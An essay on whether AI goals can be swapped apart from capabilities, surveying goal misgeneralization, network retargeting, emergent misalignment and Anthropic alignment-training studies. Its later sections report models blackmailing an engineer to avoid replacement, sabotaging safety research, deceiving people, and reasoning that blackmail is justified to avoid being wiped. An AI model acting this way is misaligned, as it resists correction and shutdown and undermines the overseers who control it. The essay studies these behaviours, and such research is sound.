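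Critics can also object that performing a task differs from wanting its result. A person who makes paperclips for the aliens will stop when the aliens stop paying. Yudkowsky's own example of an agent protecting its goals is Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. A sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximiser would resist a change to its goal for similar reasons. A language model that drops one task as soon as the user types another treats the first task more like paid work, so the user has probably replaced only an instrumental goal. The model's final goal, if it has one, might be to satisfy the user or something else.

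By Armstrong's looser, behavioural test, however, a model that reliably carries out an instruction has the goal it was given, at least while the instruction stands. A designer could make the instruction permanent and prevent users from changing it. The resulting system would behave much like an agent built for that goal, as long as the underlying model kept obeying. This supports Armstrong's claim about what people can build more than it supports the idea that a system's final goal can be replaced.

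A reader of Armstrong's draft suggested that an AI might need philosophical ability, the skill of solving confusing problems that are hard to formalise, to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that this ability might also convince every such AI that one particular goal is right. Armstrong replied that he wanted to show that this was very unlikely, not impossible. He asked why anyone should find it more believable than the same claim about mathematical ability. The reader answered that, among the agents we know about, those that tend to use philosophy to rethink how they make decisions also seem to tend to use it to choose their goals. The reader added that philosophers dislike arbitrariness.

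Another commenter objected that an agent that knows its goal has no reason to abandon it for being arbitrary, since abandoning the goal wouldn't help achieve it. The reader doubted that humans have such well-defined goals. If a trained network also starts with only a loose collection of tendencies, the reasoning that makes it more capable could also help shape its goals. That would be a form of entanglement even in a very general reasoner, but it wouldn't imply that every network settles on the same goals.

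### Harmful goals can be entangled too

Some people who worry about AI could accept the whole objection and remain just as worried. Carlsmith writes that messy goal-directedness is "quite compatible" with AIs seeking power, and points out that humans are messy too. Taylor denies that entanglement would make superintelligent AIs morally good. In a discussion of the obliqueness thesis, Taylor says that it is probably impossible to align a superintelligence with existing human values, because those values would change when translated into its ontology. On that view, entanglement is an obstacle to installing good goals as well as pointless ones.

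Readers of *Orthogonality is expensive* on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about whether a small change in an AI's goal would be enough to cause disaster. One summarised the pessimistic view, without necessarily endorsing it, that the goals compatible with human life form a thin thread through a space with a huge number of dimensions. On this view, an AI starts with a useful goal, and becoming more intelligent shifts that goal slightly. Entanglement might limit the shift to a few directions, but unless they all run along the thread, the goal will almost certainly leave it.

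The argument depends on how thin the thread is, as the same reader recognised. Suppose the thread is a tube with a radius 10 times the size of a typical shift. If the shifts are random and independent, the goal's typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of shifts, so the goal would take about 100 shifts to leave the tube. If training pushed every shift straight towards the edge, it could take about 10. If training kept correcting the goal, the goal might never leave.

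The other reader replied that human-friendly values might go together with good performance. For example, if AIs improved slowly, didn't deceive people, and were replaced by other versions whenever they misbehaved, the process would favour friendliness. This reader also doubted that every misaligned AI would be deadly, since one that wanted only to shut itself down would be harmless to everyone else.

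Entanglement could make some goals much more likely than others, but which ones would depend on what developers reward. In the hopeful scenario, friendliness comes from people's decisions about which AIs to delete, not from intelligence alone. If a company instead deleted every version that earned too little money, the same process could favour an AI that was very good at business and had no scruples.

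## What experiments show about changing goals in trained networks

Suppose engineers retrain a game-playing agent to collect gems instead of coins, and it collects fewer gems than it used to collect coins. The agent may have become less skilled, or it may still be partly pursuing coins, so the score alone isn't enough to tell whether the engineers changed its goal without changing its capabilities.

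Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this difficulty is general. They studied how a machine could infer what people want by watching them, but their proofs apply to any agent. They split an agent into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. For any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner may ignore the reward function and produce the same policy every time. An observer who sees only the policy therefore can't rule out any reward function without assuming something about the planner.

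The planner can also be perverse. A perfect planner that maximises a reward R acts exactly like a perfectly perverse planner that minimises −R. The corridor agent, which walks right from every inner cell, fits at least four descriptions:

| Planner | Reward function | What the agent would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the plan with the highest reward | 1 for entering cell 5 | It wants to reach cell 5 and is good at it |
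| Finds the plan with the lowest reward | −1 for entering cell 5 | It hates cell 5 and is hopeless at avoiding it |
| Goes right whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | It wants nothing and has a reflex |
| Takes the move that pays most at once | 1 for every move to the right | It likes moving right for its own sake |

More observation wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation. Taylor's argument about doubling probabilities and halving utilities has a similar conclusion, but only for agents that maximise expected utility.

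An obvious remedy is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward function. The second description in the table differs from the first by only two minus signs, so their programs have nearly the same length in any reasonable programming language. The programs for the last two descriptions need little beyond the policy itself, so they are close to the shortest possible.

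The sensible description of a person is probably longer than these. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of a person's planner would have to specify the size of every such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the sensible description is longer, and they label this claim a conjecture. They conclude that separating a person's goals from their mistakes requires assumptions about what counts as rational.

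Armstrong's behavioural test for goals therefore can't show that someone replaced an agent's goal and left its planner alone. With a neural network, researchers can also vary the training, edit the network's internal activity while it runs, and test skills unrelated to the goal. These experiments can help show whether capabilities persist when the goal changes, whether the goal is located in one part of the network, and whether training either the goal or the capabilities changes the other.

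### Can capabilities persist when the goal changes?

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call it **goal misgeneralization** when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

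The network did not change between training and testing, so this was not a case of a goal changing while the capabilities stayed the same. "Get the coin" and "go right" had coincided in every training level, and the agent's behavior in the new levels showed which one it had learned.

Comparing agents with different training provides better evidence. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to pursue it in the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of a training level, and the resulting agent collected coins wherever they were.

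This is a design-time swap, and it supports Armstrong's argument. The same training method, applied to slightly different levels, produces capable agents with different goals. A critic can reply that the two goals need almost the same skills, since both agents jump over the same lava in the same direction. The agents may also know different things, as Millidge's argument about lost information predicts, because an agent that only runs right has little need to learn what a coin looks like.

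A later paper on the game, *CoinRun* (2023), measured how weakly the standard agent pursued the coin. A baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time, because the coin is often in the way. The standard agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, and the paper suggests that it may simply have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Another agent kept learning in the test levels without any reward information there, and it went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. This is closer to swapping a goal through retraining, and it suggests that further learning can correct a goal without new rewards.

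It is less clear that any of these agents has a final goal. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed an agent in a maze with keys and locked chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The surplus keys were worthless, and collecting them delayed its reward. The agent seems to have come to pursue an instrumental goal, collecting keys, for its own sake.

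The same behaviour could also come from a habit of picking up any key in reach. Langosco and colleagues have a formal test for telling goals from habits. It compares the probability that an agent pursuing some reward would take the observed path with the probability that a "device", meaning an arbitrary policy that nobody has optimised, would take it. If the first is higher on average and the agent still earns little of the intended reward, they count the case as goal misgeneralization. But the calculation needs prior probabilities for the possible rewards and devices, and a model of how an agent pursues a reward. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can't avoid assumptions of this kind.

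In language models, researchers can swap goals that differ more. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a Model Spec, a developer's statement of how it wants a model to behave. They did this after the models had learned from general text but before the usual training in good behaviour. Two models that then received identical training in good behaviour could still adopt different values, depending on which Model Spec the documents had discussed.

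This too is a design-time swap. The values came after much of the general knowledge, and that knowledge evidently didn't dictate them, which helps Armstrong's case. A critic can answer that both sets of values can be found in human writing. The values are also closer to character traits than to a final goal that organises everything the model does.

### Is there one place to make the change?

A run-time swap needs something like a goal slot. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for one in a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. The network has 3.5 million adjustable values. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

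The choice between them is partly predictable. Across about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model using three distances, including the cheese's distance from the point where the routes split, was right 82.4% of the time. Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after Mini and colleagues allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it. This suggests that seeing cheese nearby triggers the network to pursue it, which is the kind of habit Belrose and Pope describe.

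Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network, with 128 channels that are each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers forming a rough map of the maze. They inspected the channels and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected the network's moves, they replaced the channels' activity with activity recorded in a different maze. The network's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, though not entirely, through the information they carry about the cheese's location.

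One experiment changed just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers. Setting a single point in one of the channels to a high value often made the network head for the corresponding part of the maze instead of the real cheese. This required no retraining, and the network could still navigate around the walls.

But the control was only partial. The network was much harder to steer to some places than others, and steering worked less well for targets far from the route to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues measured success by the average probability of each move along the direct path to the target. In small mazes, editing the single channel gave an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have been tracking it in other ways the researchers hadn't found. They describe the goal as redundant and distributed, but also retargetable.

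People who think goals are replaceable can cite the retargeting, in which a tiny edit redirected navigation skills that training had built for something else, while critics can cite the redundancy and the network's persistent tendency to head for the corner. Whether the edit changed a goal at all is also debatable. The network behaved as if the cheese had moved, as an agent would if someone deceived it about the cheese's location. On that reading, the edit changed a belief and left the goal of reaching the cheese intact. An engineer who could only plant false beliefs about cheese would have no obvious way to make the network avoid cheese or look for the longest route.

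Looking inside a network doesn't remove the need for assumptions. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a system's internal states. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger, and researchers have to decide which goals to look for before they can test for them. They also criticise a method that trains a classifier to recognise goal-directed activity inside networks. The classifier's examples come from networks trained in two different ways, and the method's developers simply assume that one way produces goal-directedness.

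This conclusion undermines the dispute about swapping goals less than it seems to, because researchers can measure whether an edited network still solves mazes and reaches the places they choose without deciding what its goal really is. But they can't conclude from the edit alone that they have replaced a final goal.

A trained agent may not have a single goal. Agents like those in the CoinRun experiments have two learned parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward during training. Langosco and colleagues found that the two parts learned different substitutes for the intended goal. The actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to value a location. Someone who took the critic's estimate for the agent's goal would mispredict the agent's behavior.

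Developers might be able to train a network so that its goals are separate from its capabilities, which ordinary training doesn't do. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Anthropic researchers study a way to confine potentially dangerous knowledge to particular modules of a language model, so that an operator can switch those modules on or off. The method applies to knowledge, and goals may be harder to confine. Still, how entangled a network is depends partly on how people train it.

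### Does training one thing move the other?

If goals and capabilities share structure, training aimed at one should sometimes affect the other. In 2025 several research groups found that training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. Researchers call this **emergent misalignment**. The model may give harmful advice, deceive people or sabotage safety research.

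As a test of swapping goals by retraining, this result gives some support to both Armstrong and his critics. Training on a programming task changed the model's character, which is an unwelcome side effect for anyone hoping to adjust one part of a network at a time. Yet deceiving people and sabotaging research both take ability, so the change of character can't have destroyed the model's skills, though it may have reduced them somewhat. The spread from code to advice also mainly links one kind of behaviour to another, while a critic of Armstrong needs evidence of a link between goals and general ability.

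In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried to improve the character of older Claude models, which sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, the operators are about to replace the model, and it can stop them by blackmailing an engineer. The researchers averaged the rate of bad behaviour over three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

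Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting temptations very similar to those in the test only reduced its rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But this training didn't reduce bad behaviour on separate, automated audits.

Training on a quite different set of examples produced equally good test results with about one twenty-eighth of the data. In these examples, a human user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19%. The model trained on the full version also did best on an automated assessment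 of general alignment.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, with no demonstrations of the desired behaviour in such dilemmas. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

Both sides can find support in these results. A model that learns to give good advice and then refuses to commit blackmail seems to have something general that governs many kinds of behaviour, which developers can apparently change by retraining. But direct practice did not carry over to the audits, which suggests instead that the model has separate habits that developers have to correct one by one. Its good behaviour also depended on the role it was playing, as Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

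Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the improvements would last. They gave several versions of a smaller model further reinforcement learning, and the versions trained on the constitution kept their advantage. This was an easy test because the added training rewarded harmless behaviour. A harder test would reward the model for something that conflicts with its values, such as making money for a client by any available means. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating.

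During this further training, the researchers tracked behaviour in the dilemmas, knowledge of the constitution and general alignment. These measures would not show whether a more scrupulous model had become slightly worse at mathematics or programming. The experiment therefore shows that retraining can change a capable model's behaviour, but not whether doing so weakens its other abilities, the question on which Armstrong's critics most need evidence.

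The training also doesn't seem to have given the model a new final goal. In one scenario, the model's instructions tell it to serve American interests. Before the training, a typical model reasons that blackmail is justified because it can't serve those interests if its operators wipe it. After the training, it still accepts the assignment but reasons that it is "meant to serve American interests through legitimate means", and it lets the operators wipe it. The training changed the means the model would use, whereas Armstrong's surgery on the charity worker would have kept the worker's methods and replaced the purpose.

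Even these more modest changes are hard to make thoroughly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is evidence against any easily accessible goal slot in current language models. It is weaker evidence that their goals and capabilities are inseparable, because a change could also fail to spread if the training examples were too narrow, as happened with the coins.

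Checking whether a change has spread is becoming harder too. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Someone who sees only a retrained model's good behaviour is then in the same position as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, and will have to examine the model's internal activity to learn more.
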